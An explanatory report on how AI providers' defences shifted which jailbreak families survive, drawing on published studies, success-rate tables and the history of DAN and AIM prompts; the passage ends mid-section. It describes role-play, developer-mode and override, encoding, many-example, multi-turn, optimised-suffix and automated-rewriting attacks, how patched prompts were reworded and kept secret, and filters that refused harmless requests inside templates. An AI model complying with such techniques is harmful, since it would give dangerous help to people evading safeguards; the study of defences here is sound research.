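# How AI providers' defences changed which jailbreaks survive

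## What are jailbreak families, and how could a defence select among them?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. People began looking for ways around these refusals as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The early jailbreaks were blocks of text that anyone could paste into the chat window, and users traded them on social media and dedicated websites. The companies responded by altering models so that known prompts failed, training models on examples of attacks, adding separate filters for inputs and outputs, and paying outsiders to report weaknesses.

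These defences do not stop all jailbreaks equally well. A model that has learned to refuse when a user asks it to play a villain may still answer the same question if it is encoded. If attackers notice what still works and copy it, the defence changes the mix of jailbreaks in use as well as their number. This effect is called selection pressure, and it acts on jailbreak families, which are groups of jailbreaks that share a working principle, such as role-play or encoding, regardless of their wording.

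### Templates, payloads and success rates

Most jailbreaks have two parts, a payload, which is the harmful request, and a template, which is the reusable text around it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines an attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. The payload in its running example asks what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalises a jailbreak as a transformation τ that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt P′ = τ(P). The transformation may add text around the request. It may also re-encode the whole request, in which case the reusable part is a procedure rather than text. Searching for repeated wording therefore finds copied templates easily but rarely finds copied procedures.

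Some templates work for only some payloads, whereas a universal jailbreak is one strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses this standard because a novice who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need specific, correct answers to a long series of questions and could not check them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, adds two lower grades. A minor jailbreak gets answers that the filters block only as a precaution, and a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behaviour.

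The usual measure of a jailbreak's strength is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many papers instead use the term for the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. If a single try works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1% and K is 392, the number of tries in a published comparison of attacks by Huang and colleagues, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to the small open model Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of the same model by Chu and colleagues, which used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%. Much of a jailbreak's apparent success may therefore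 come from repeated attempts.

The reported success rate also depends on the judge, usually another language model that labels each answer as harmful or not. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge labels correctly, and FPR the share of failures it labels as successes, the reported rate will average TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other. The same can happen between families. Strings of nonsense characters may push a model into rambling answers that judges mislabel as compliance, and a family that relies on such strings will then look stronger than it is.

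### The main families

Role-play jailbreaks ask the model to speak as a character who has no rules. The best-known early one was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". A similar type puts the request inside a novel, a lesson or a hypothetical case. The request itself is usually still written in plain words within the story.

Special-mode and instruction-override jailbreaks claim, without a fictional frame, that a developer mode is on or that the model's earlier instructions no longer apply. They rely on the model's tendency to obey whatever looks like a command from someone with authority. Many shared prompts combine these claims with a persona, so the line between this family and role-play is blurry.

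Obfuscation disguises a request, an answer or both. Methods include misspellings, code words, ciphers, computer code and languages with few speakers online, and the attack works only if the model can undo the disguise. Related attacks, called reconstruction attacks, split the request into harmless-looking pieces, which the model then reassembles. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2025 survey by Hong, Feng and colleagues, classifies them separately, as decomposition.

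Many-example prompts exploit a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then places the real request at the end. Large prompts of this kind need a model that accepts very long inputs.

A multi-turn attack uses several messages, each of which can look harmless on its own. Hong and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In one, the attacker splits the request across the conversation. In the other, each message goes a little further than the last, as in the attack that Russinovich and colleagues named Crescendo.

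Machine-optimised suffixes are strings that a search program finds and an attacker appends to a request. They tend to look like gibberish. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs access to a model's internal numbers to guide the search. But suffixes found on one model often work on others, according to the review *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

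In automatic rewriting, a second language model, the attacker, drafts a jailbreak prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. This requires no knowledge of how the target works internally. Peng and colleagues report that one such system, PAIR, often needs fewer than 20 queries.

This list mixes ways of producing jailbreaks with kinds of jailbreak, since rewriting by a model may produce a role-play story or a cipher. Published classifications have the same problem and handle it in different ways. *BELLS-O* (2026), which tests external filters that supervise a model, sorts techniques into disguises of language and symbols, psychological pressure, and manipulation of meaning and structure. It leaves out attacks that must be generated afresh for each target. Peng and colleagues use six classes based on how an attack is created. *JailBound* (2026) adds a class for hybrids that combine several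 tactics. Any claim that attacks are converging on fewer families depends heavily on the choice of scheme, because a prompt that wraps encoded text in a persona counts as role-play in one dataset, obfuscation in another and a hybrid in a third.

### Why they work: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The account that most later work starts from is that of Wei and colleagues, who proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

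They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. An instruction to open the reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement is harmless in itself, so the model follows it. A refusal is very unlikely to come after such an opening, so the model goes on to answer the request. The team checked that the specific wording caused the effect. On GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, the cheerful opening produced harmful answers to 22% of 32 test requests, compared with 6% when a plain "Hello!" replaced it. A list of rules against the usual phrases of refusal produced harmful answers to 25%, and inverting the rules reduced this to zero.

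Mismatched generalisation, the other failure, occurs because a model's pretraining on an enormous body of text covers far more than its safety training does. Without anyone intending it, a large model picks up Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of ordinary characters, but the examples that teach it to refuse are nearly all in ordinary language. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) later described both failures in terms of the domains of language that each stage of training covers.

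Role-play, special modes and overrides mainly exploit competing objectives. Wei and colleagues say this of DAN, which gives the model many instructions about how to play the character. Obfuscation and reconstruction exploit mismatched generalisation. The remaining families fit less neatly, and the 2023 paper listed multi-turn attacks among its open questions. A long conversation exploits the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said, which is a competing objective, but Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that safety training often covers only single turns, which is a mismatch. Many-example prompts probably combine the two, because the model's tendency to continue a pattern competes with refusal and the prompt is far longer than those in safety training. An optimised suffix is unlike anything in that training, and the search that finds it typically aims for an agreeable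 opening to the model's reply. Rewriting by a model can exploit either failure, depending on what the attacker model writes.

In the tests, models from the same period could respond differently. Each figure below is the share of the 32 requests that drew an on-topic harmful answer.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a shared role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
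| A shared "developer mode" prompt | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Style restriction (short words only) | 69% | 22% | 25% |
| Base64 encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| No jailbreak | 3% | 3% | 0% |

Combined attacks succeeded most often. One that joined competing-objective tricks to Base64 and several formatting demands succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea, hypothesizing that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination is further from its safety training. The theory's weak point is that outsiders could not inspect how the companies had trained GPT-4 or Claude, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

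### Where each defence acts

Suppose a user asks how to purify a restricted chemical, using a role-play template. On a commercial service in 2026, the request faces several barriers, each of which uses different information.

The provider knows which account is sending a message before the message arrives. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal standard to accounts it rates as higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the preparations for its GPT-6 Astra model.

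An input classifier then scores the prompt. This is a separate model, usually smaller than the main one, that only estimates whether a text is harmful. The prompt in the example is easy to classify because the persona does nothing to hide the question about the chemical. But the classifier does not see the answer, so it has to predict from the prompt alone what the main model will produce. It must also be able to understand the prompt. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that a filter too weak to decode Base64 could not flag a request in Base64, and argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

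If the prompt gets through, the main model may still refuse it because of its training. The model can use the whole conversation, and if it can decode a disguised request well enough to answer, it could in principle also refuse. However, the attacker's text directly influences the same model that decides whether to refuse. Providers have added safeguards at this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which monitor the model during generation and can interrupt an unsafe answer. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, when a classifier suspects that a user is seeking spam or malware.

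The output classifier then scores the answer as it appears. In the version that Sharma and colleagues built, it updates the score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold. The persona no longer matters, since a purification procedure is recognisable whichever character recites it. But this classifier isn't given the prompt, and an answer in a private code may make no sense without the message that set up the code. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to arrange coded replies.

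Providers review accounts afterwards, across many conversations. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns no single moment would reveal, and Anthropic investigates repeated violations and can act against the account. Review can detect a persistent user even if each message looked tolerable. It cannot take back an answer, and it is less effective when activity is hard to connect. For example, the threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes people who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

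These layers fail separately. When a researcher posted apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that its classifiers run independently of the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not switch them off. Some published figures measure only one layer. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous model, but the system card explains that these tests use the main model without the production safeguards. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the model's own training is the only layer an attacker faces.

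Each layer of defence should therefore work best against different families. Training on role-play examples should work best against role-play jailbreaks. An input classifier should catch every family that leaves the harmful request readable, and an output classifier should catch every family that produces answers in plain language, however strange the prompt. Account review should work best against methods that need many visible failures before a success, such as automatic rewriting. These predictions are based on the design of the layers, and a real defence may miss attacks it should catch.

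### What selection requires

Natural selection requires variation, unequal survival, and survivors that leave copies. All three conditions have counterparts among jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks clearly vary. Wei and colleagues had 30 methods to test by mid-2023, and two years later Hong and colleagues gathered 445,752 distinct jailbreak entries from 14 sources, though many of those entries share a template.

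In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested whether some jailbreak families survive better than others. They ran 50 prompts from each of five families on seven small open-weight models. Obfuscation drew at least partly harmful answers 62% of the time, hypothetical framing 53%, role-play 14%, and overrides and plain requests 8% each. Each family supplied a fifth of the attempts, so obfuscation accounts for about 43% of the successes and role-play for about 10%. The ranking is provisional because a language model judged the answers, and nobody has validated its ratings against human labels. It also rated only 7% of the answers to obfuscated prompts as fully harmful. Under a cruder judge in the same study, one Llama model looked more than twice as vulnerable as another, but the gap nearly disappeared under the language model judge.

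The 43% result also shows why unequal survival alone is not enough for selection. The mix of successful jailbreaks in that experiment differed greatly from the mix attempted, but the attempts themselves did not change because the experimenters had fixed them. Outside the experiment, attempts shift only if people learn what worked and repeat it. People have had ways to do this. Peng and colleagues describe online communities that refine shared prompts together and work around new defences, and Jailbreak Chat, the site from which Wei's team took its role-play prompts, let visitors vote on prompts. But defenders can read the same pages. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. Its draft severity scale of July 2026 gives a technique the maximum score for discoverability once it is public, which Anthropic treats as making the technique more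 dangerous. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep valuable methods secret, which would keep those methods from spreading.

The comparison with biology fails in one respect, because attackers design new variants with a particular defence in mind, while mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. A search program can also produce similar attacks many times without copying text. Two people who independently switch from role-play to ciphers change the mix of attacks just as copying does.

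### Three outcomes that look alike

When a jailbreak disappears from view, at least three different things may have happened, and they call for different evidence.

After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier, and it says the reported technique now fails in over 99% of cases. Rerunning an old prompt can show that it has stopped working, but not whether a reworded version would get through. Regression tests, in which a provider replays every jailbreak it has on file, have the same limit.

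Alternatively, a whole family may have stopped working. Claude v1.3 is the clearest early case. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and report that all the role-play attacks failed on it, including ones that worked on GPT-4, although their results include a developer-mode variant that succeeded on 9% of requests. The model also refused a harmless control question inside the role-play templates, which suggests that it was reacting to the template as much as to the request inside it. Yet at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests. To show that a whole family no longer works, a tester has to write new members of it with different wording and find that those fail too.

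The last possibility is that people stop using a family that still works. They may have found an easier method, lost interest, or moved to a model with weaker safeguards (displacement). The only way to detect this is to test the abandoned prompts, or new ones like them, on the current system. A falling count of role-play prompts on a forum is consistent with all of these possibilities, and only the first two are relevant to whether the defence blocked an attack.

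### Other reasons for the mix to change

Even a real shift from one jailbreak family to another may not have been caused by a defence. The best check is to run the same attacks on the same model with and without the defence, and to repeat the experiment on each model. Niloy and Rahaman had models paraphrase each prompt before answering it. Successful attacks fell from 9 in 20 to 1 in 20 on Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 10 to 12 on Mistral 7B. The samples are tiny and this part of the study used the cruder judge, but the contrast suggests that results from one model shouldn't be generalised to others. Records of the jailbreaks people use in the wild allow no such control, so any reading of them has to consider four rival explanations.

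Greater model capability makes some attacks possible and may stop others from working. Base64 attacks succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34% on GPT-4, because the newer model could read the encoding. The older one gave confused or off-topic replies 91% of the time. A rise in encoded prompts in the spring of 2023 could therefore have happened because the encoding had just begun to work, rather than because of a crackdown on role-play. Wei and colleagues expected the trend to continue as models learned more ciphers.

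New model features also make new jailbreak families possible. Attackers couldn't use prompts with hundreds of worked examples until models accepted inputs of that length, and they couldn't attack through images until models accepted images. When such families appeared therefore depended more on when those features were released than on changes in filters.

When people move to different sites to share jailbreaks, the data collected about them can change. Peng and colleagues note a shift from general discussion sites to dedicated prompt-aggregation websites. A dataset that kept sampling the old sites would show a decline in sharing, and new users of the aggregation sites may prefer different jailbreak families from the start.

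Researchers' attention is the hardest to correct for, because so much of the evidence consists of research papers and their datasets. Hong and colleagues complain that most public resources over-represent early single-turn, DAN-style prompts and leave other kinds of attack under-explored. But researchers also have an incentive to study new kinds of attack, because papers on them are easier to publish than yet another on role-play. Together, these habits could produce a record in which role-play dominates the early years and attacks become more varied later, even if the people misusing chatbots had not changed their methods.

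## What happened when providers blocked the prompts people were sharing?

The role-play prompt DAN has the best-documented history of any early jailbreak. Know Your Meme, a website about internet fads, dates the first guide to it on Reddit's ChatGPT forum to 15 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces the idea to a 22-year-old college student. Within days of the student's post, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. ChatGPT refused certain questions even while playing DAN, and reminding it to stay in character made no difference.

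Reddit users then reworded the blocked prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. At some point they noticed that asking the chatbot to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, which went viral in February 2023, added a game in which the character lost points for slipping out of its role.

The users suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes one by one. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but the suspicion is plausible because its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Chance may also explain some of the reports, because ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts. A prompt that works half the time will fail both times for a quarter of the people who try it twice, and some of them will conclude that OpenAI has patched it.

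### What people shared in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled a much larger record than the anecdotes from Reddit, which can't show how common this cycle was. They collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks, identified mostly by labels that each platform's users had attached. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

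Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts shared only one. But 28 accounts kept producing them for more than 100 days. The busiest refined and posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over about eight months, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of jailbreaks to see which descended from one another. Their measure, the Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked two prompts if the resulting similarity score was above 0.5, which kept fewer than one in 200 of the possible links. They then ran a standard algorithm that finds clusters with many links inside them and few between them. It found 131, which the researchers call communities.

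About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts. These lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts on two sources, while the larger communities lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts on seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and vary a prompt once it proves effective, while the rest soon vanish. That would be selection, as the comparison with biology requires. However, popularity was only weakly related to success in their tests. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the eleven largest communities succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a random sample from the smaller ones. A prompt's popularity may have depended as much on luck, timing and a good Reddit title as on whether it worked.

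These communities are also much narrower than jailbreak families. Because the measure compares characters, two role-play prompts that express the same idea in different words end up in different communities. "DAN" is among the characteristic keywords of four of the eleven largest communities, and nearly all eleven use role-play, instruction overrides or both. So when a community disappears from this dataset, a particular wording has disappeared, but the jailbreak family may be as common as before.

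Shen and colleagues' "Basic" community contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. These average 426 tokens and use one tactic, turning the chatbot into DAN and insisting repeatedly that DAN need not follow the rules. Prompts in the "Advanced" community average 934 tokens and combine several tactics: orders to disregard earlier instructions, claims that a developer mode is on, false statements about what the model knows, and demands that it always give some answer.

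"Basic" runs from 8 January to 11 October 2023 and "Advanced" from 8 February to 15 November, so people were sharing both for eight months. This overlap doesn't fit a simple replacement, in which attackers turned to "Advanced" once providers had blocked "Basic".

Jailbreak prompts also grew longer during the year. They averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as ordinary prompts. Their average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, all months in which OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues think attackers wrote longer prompts to get past better safeguards.

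Three peaks are limited evidence, and the headline features of the September update were images and speech. The sources of prompts were also changing. Most new jailbreaks had come from Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75% came from websites. Two of the eleven largest communities appeared only on one such site, FlowGPT, and the prompts in one of them averaged 1,050 tokens. The move to websites could therefore have raised the average length without anyone reacting to a safeguard. Longer prompts were also not clearly more successful, since the rank correlation between length and success was 0.156, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

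There is better evidence that some people responded by keeping their prompts secret. A community called "Anarchy" began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments and found members asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

### Three versions of GPT-3.5

OpenAI offers developers dated versions of its models, called snapshots, so researchers can run the same prompts on an older and a newer model. Shen and colleagues did this with the GPT-3.5 snapshots of 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. They took five prompts from each of the eleven largest communities (the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random) and combined each with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy forbade. They asked every question five times and counted an answer as a success only if it provided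 the requested content. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller communities.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | No jailbreak | Largest communities, average | Largest communities, best prompt | Smaller communities, average | Smaller communities, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

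The figures in the column for plain questions are high because the policy forbade things that the model did anyway, such as writing campaign emails for political lobbying. The model answered 96.7% of plain questions about political lobbying, compared with 5.3% of those about illegal activities.

The share of undisguised questions that the model answered hardly changed between March and November, which suggests that OpenAI had not made it more cautious about dangerous subjects in general. The November snapshot answered 41.6% of undisguised questions but only 10.3% of the same questions inside a popular jailbreak, so using the template now made an answer less likely. Of the 55 prompts from the largest communities, 39 now succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best on the older snapshots.

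In their most telling check, Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 makes, inside the blocked templates. The November snapshot still refused, so the templates themselves must have triggered the refusals. Claude v1.3 had behaved in much the same way with a harmless control question earlier that year. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. They could not tell from outside whether it was a separate filter in front of the model or a result of training, since either would produce these numbers.

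Small changes in wording restored part of the prompts' lost success. The average success rate for the largest communities rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, and the rate for the best prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Even the highest of those averages is below the 41.6% for plain questions, so the safeguard must have caught more than exact copies, and it seems to have covered close variants of known prompts too.

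Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests for the chatbot to play a character in a game or story. A safeguard broad enough to block rule-breaking personas in general would probably have blocked many of those requests too. The refusal to add 1 and 1 is harmless in practice because hardly anyone puts arithmetic in a DAN prompt, but plenty of people want a chatbot to play a villain.

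The November change also reduced the success of popular prompts somewhat more. Prompts from the largest communities kept 15% of their March success rate, while those from smaller communities kept 25%. Three prompts from the smaller communities, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time. Blocking the prompts a provider sees most often would produce this pattern, and would reward people who kept their prompts to themselves. But the difference is modest, and a sample of 129 prompts is more likely to include a few exceptional ones than a sample of 55.

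### Did patching end the original DAN prompts?

Shen and colleagues note that nobody in their data shared a "Basic" prompt after October 2023, and suggest that continued patching by providers such as OpenAI may be the reason. The timing fits this explanation poorly. The last "Basic" prompt dates from 11 October, 26 days before the snapshot that blocked such prompts. On the June snapshot, the newest of the three at that point, prompts from the largest communities still worked two-thirds of the time.

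The suggestion could still be right if the chat product differed from the snapshots. Most people who shared DAN pasted it into ChatGPT, while Shen and colleagues tested the snapshots sold to developers. OpenAI could change ChatGPT at any time, as Murati's remark about weekly updates implies, and could add hidden instructions or filters that the snapshots lacked. It may well have blocked "Basic" in ChatGPT weeks or months before it put a similar safeguard into a snapshot. Reports from December 2022 are consistent with this, because users were already complaining that the first DAN prompt had failed. Outsiders can't now test the ChatGPT of October 2023, so this remains possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

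Several other explanations fit the dates just as well. Of the eleven largest communities, six, including "Basic", shared their last prompt before the November snapshot. The earliest of these ended in May, although the shared prompts still worked on the snapshots then. The five remaining communities continued after 6 November, three of them into December, even though prompts like theirs now mostly failed on the newest version.

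Part of the pattern comes from the sources. The website Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, and five of the 14 sources contributed no prompt dated later than September, so a wording that circulated mainly in those sources may only seem to die out. The dataset also has a gap at the beginning, since "Basic" starts on 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after DAN had appeared on Reddit.

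DAN prompts continued to appear after "Basic" ended. Another of the largest communities, which also has "DAN" as a leading keyword but puts the character into a fictional scene, includes a prompt from 29 November 2023. So it seems that one way of writing DAN went out of use in October, rather than DAN as a whole. Patching, newer versions that people liked better, or the move from Reddit and Discord to FlowGPT may have caused this.

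### Fortnightly tests in 2024

A comparison of three snapshots shows a change between June and November 2023, but it covers only prompts that people wrote by hand. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks of many kinds on nine models, using the same 160 questions. Three of the attacks were the prompts with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat: the persona prompt AIM and two developer-mode prompts. An earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), includes a test that the team repeated every two weeks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

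After GPT-3.5 moved from its June 2023 snapshot to a January 2024 one on 16 February 2024, handwritten prompts lost much of their effect, and so did most obfuscation attacks. Three automated methods remained relatively stable. PAIR and TAP rewrite prompts automatically, and GPTFuzz produces variations on human-written templates. GPT-4 changed little over the same period.

GPT-4 serves as a rough control. The testers used the same attacks on both models, so a change in their method would probably have affected both sets of results. The update to GPT-3.5 therefore likely caused the drop. Smaller changes from one fortnight to the next deserve less weight, because the team found that results could vary even when the model version stayed the same.

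The GPT-3.5 in this test was still the June 2023 snapshot more than three months after OpenAI released the November one. Developers who requested "GPT-3.5" without specifying a snapshot may therefore not have encountered the new safeguard until February 2024, which would help explain why people were still sharing old templates in December 2023.

It is harder to say what the update changed. Recognising templates would explain why AIM and the developer-mode prompts failed, but not obviously why the obfuscation attacks did, since those disguise the request itself. Translating requests into Zulu, for example, had worked 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 in the main comparison. OpenAI had released a new version of the model, and a before-and-after test can't separate a deliberate block from the side effects of other changes.

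Another experiment by Chu and colleagues helps to explain why the rewriting methods lasted. They generated prompts against Vicuna, a small open model, and sent the finished texts to the other eight models. PAIR's prompts succeeded 40% of the time on average, the same rate as plain requests with no jailbreak. When the team ran PAIR afresh against each of those eight models, the average was about 63%. TAP's prompts transferred better, at 54% against 64% for fresh runs. At least for PAIR, the search method survives an update better than the prompts it produces, because the search can adjust to whatever the current model refuses.

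Averages over all 160 questions understate how useful a transferred prompt can be, because the models would answer many of them without a jailbreak. On requests about illegal activities, the eight models answered 3% of plain questions and 26% of those inside transferred prompts, across all methods combined.

Chu's team also placed eight external defences around the models. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, was the most effective against shared prompts. It reduced AIM's average success from 62% to zero and GPTFuzz's from 58% to 1%, although GPTFuzz had held up well through the GPT-3.5 update. TAP fell only from 65% to 59%. Chu and colleagues argue that methods which start from known human-written prompts are easy to detect because the texts they produce resemble one another and look unlike ordinary use. With all eight defences in place, every such method dropped to about zero, including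 the one with the study's highest success rate, 87%. PAIR still succeeded 16% of the time, TAP 19%, and DrAttack, an obfuscation method that replaces words with harmless-looking synonyms, 36%.

An attack's strength on an undefended model was therefore a poor guide to whether it would last. Under this kind of defence, the attacks that lasted had the least predictable wording. Among people who share prompts by hand, that favours those who keep rewriting them, as the users who numbered their versions of DAN were already doing in early 2023. A fixed detector also faces prompts whose wording keeps changing.

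### Old templates on newer models

Chu and colleagues included several models more recent than GPT-3.5. The newest was DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 39% | 38% | 49% |
| AIM (persona prompt) | 13% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Base64 encoding | 11% | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 21% | 76% | 49% |
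| PAIR | 48% | 41% | 80% | 92% |
| TAP | 44% | 43% | 71% | 76% |

Meta's Llama models show the same pattern as GPT-3.5's November snapshot. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of questions asked plainly, but none when the same questions were placed inside the AIM prompt. Chu and colleagues conclude that whether such models refuse depends on the jailbreak text as well as the request. PAIR and TAP barely improve on plain questions overall, but the average again obscures the most important cases. On requests for malicious software, Llama 3.1 refused every plain question and every AIM prompt, while PAIR and TAP each succeeded 30% of the time.

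DeepSeek-V3 answered every question asked inside the AIM template. AIM had been circulating since the spring of 2023, well over a year before the model came out, and it worked better on DeepSeek-V3 than on the GPT-4 of its own time. A shared prompt can be useless on one company's models and fully effective on another's, because each provider patches, or neglects to patch, its own models. The old prompts also stay online for anyone to try on the next release. Prompts were already working across providers in 2023. About 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT targeted GPT-3.5, but the best prompts that Shen and colleagues tested also succeeded more than 90% of the time on models from Google, Databricks and two other developers.

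Researchers still use these templates. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks, including DAN, AIM and Developer Mode, on 15 open-weight models. A program choosing from the set could reach an average success rate of up to 97%. That figure is for the whole set, so it does not show whether DAN itself still works.

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of snapshots of a commercial model from 2025 or 2026. The GPT-3.5 figures cover only one model between March 2023 and February 2024, when OpenAI's defences were simpler than they are now. If a commercial service refuses DAN today, asking for 1 + 1 inside the old template would still show whether the template or the request triggers the refusal.

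## How fast do shared jailbreaks change, and can a filter keep up by retraining?

A provider can replace a filter far more often than it can replace a large model. Retraining an input classifier takes hours, so in principle a provider could update it whenever new jailbreaks start to circulate. How often it would need to do so depends on how quickly jailbreaks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured the rate of change with a dated collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

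### Ten months of jailbreaks, partly simulated

The best evidence would be the companies' own logs, but those are private, so Piet's team combined public sources. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from the collection that Shen and colleagues assembled. Piet's team relabelled that collection by hand and discarded nearly two-thirds of its distinct jailbreak entries. Many of the discarded entries were long role-play stories written to get explicit content, which nobody could reuse for another request.

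The other 3,000 are simulated uses of 76 templates from Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors voted on prompts. The team took vote counts (upvotes minus downvotes) from 188 archived copies of the site and assumed that votes changed steadily between copies. It then drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day, assuming two equally common kinds of user. A novice favours well-known templates, so the chance of picking template i is its share of all votes, vᵢ / (v₁ + … + vₘ). An experienced user follows trends, so the chance depends on how fast each template is gaining votes. If one template has 300 votes and gains one a day, while another has 100 and gains nine a day, novices would choose the first three times as often as the second, and experienced users would choose the second nine times as often as the first.

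About three-quarters of the jailbreaks in the dataset are 76 texts repeated roughly 40 times each with different payloads. How the mix changes over time depends on a guess about how votes translate into use, which only the companies could check. The dates are approximate because the team counted a template as present only from the day it received the most votes. The site also stopped updating after May, so some of the change later in the year may be votes shifting among templates that had been online for months.

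### How quickly a fixed detector went out of date

Piet's team fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of labelled data and tested it on the next nine. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% at the end. The threshold matters because harmless prompts vastly outnumber jailbreaks on a real service. A false positive rate of 0.1% blocks 1,000 of every million harmless prompts, and a rate of 1% blocks 10,000.

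Misses rose 27-fold, but after nine months the detector still caught about 95% of jailbreaks. That fits the slow turnover of DAN prompts in Shen's data. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because it comes from a single training run. When the team repeated its main comparison ten times, the fixed detector caught an average of 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, give or take two points.

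Filters can lose more than this when the new prompts are less familiar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares how well a set of published filters handle public benchmarks and novel prompts. Every filter did worse on the novel prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

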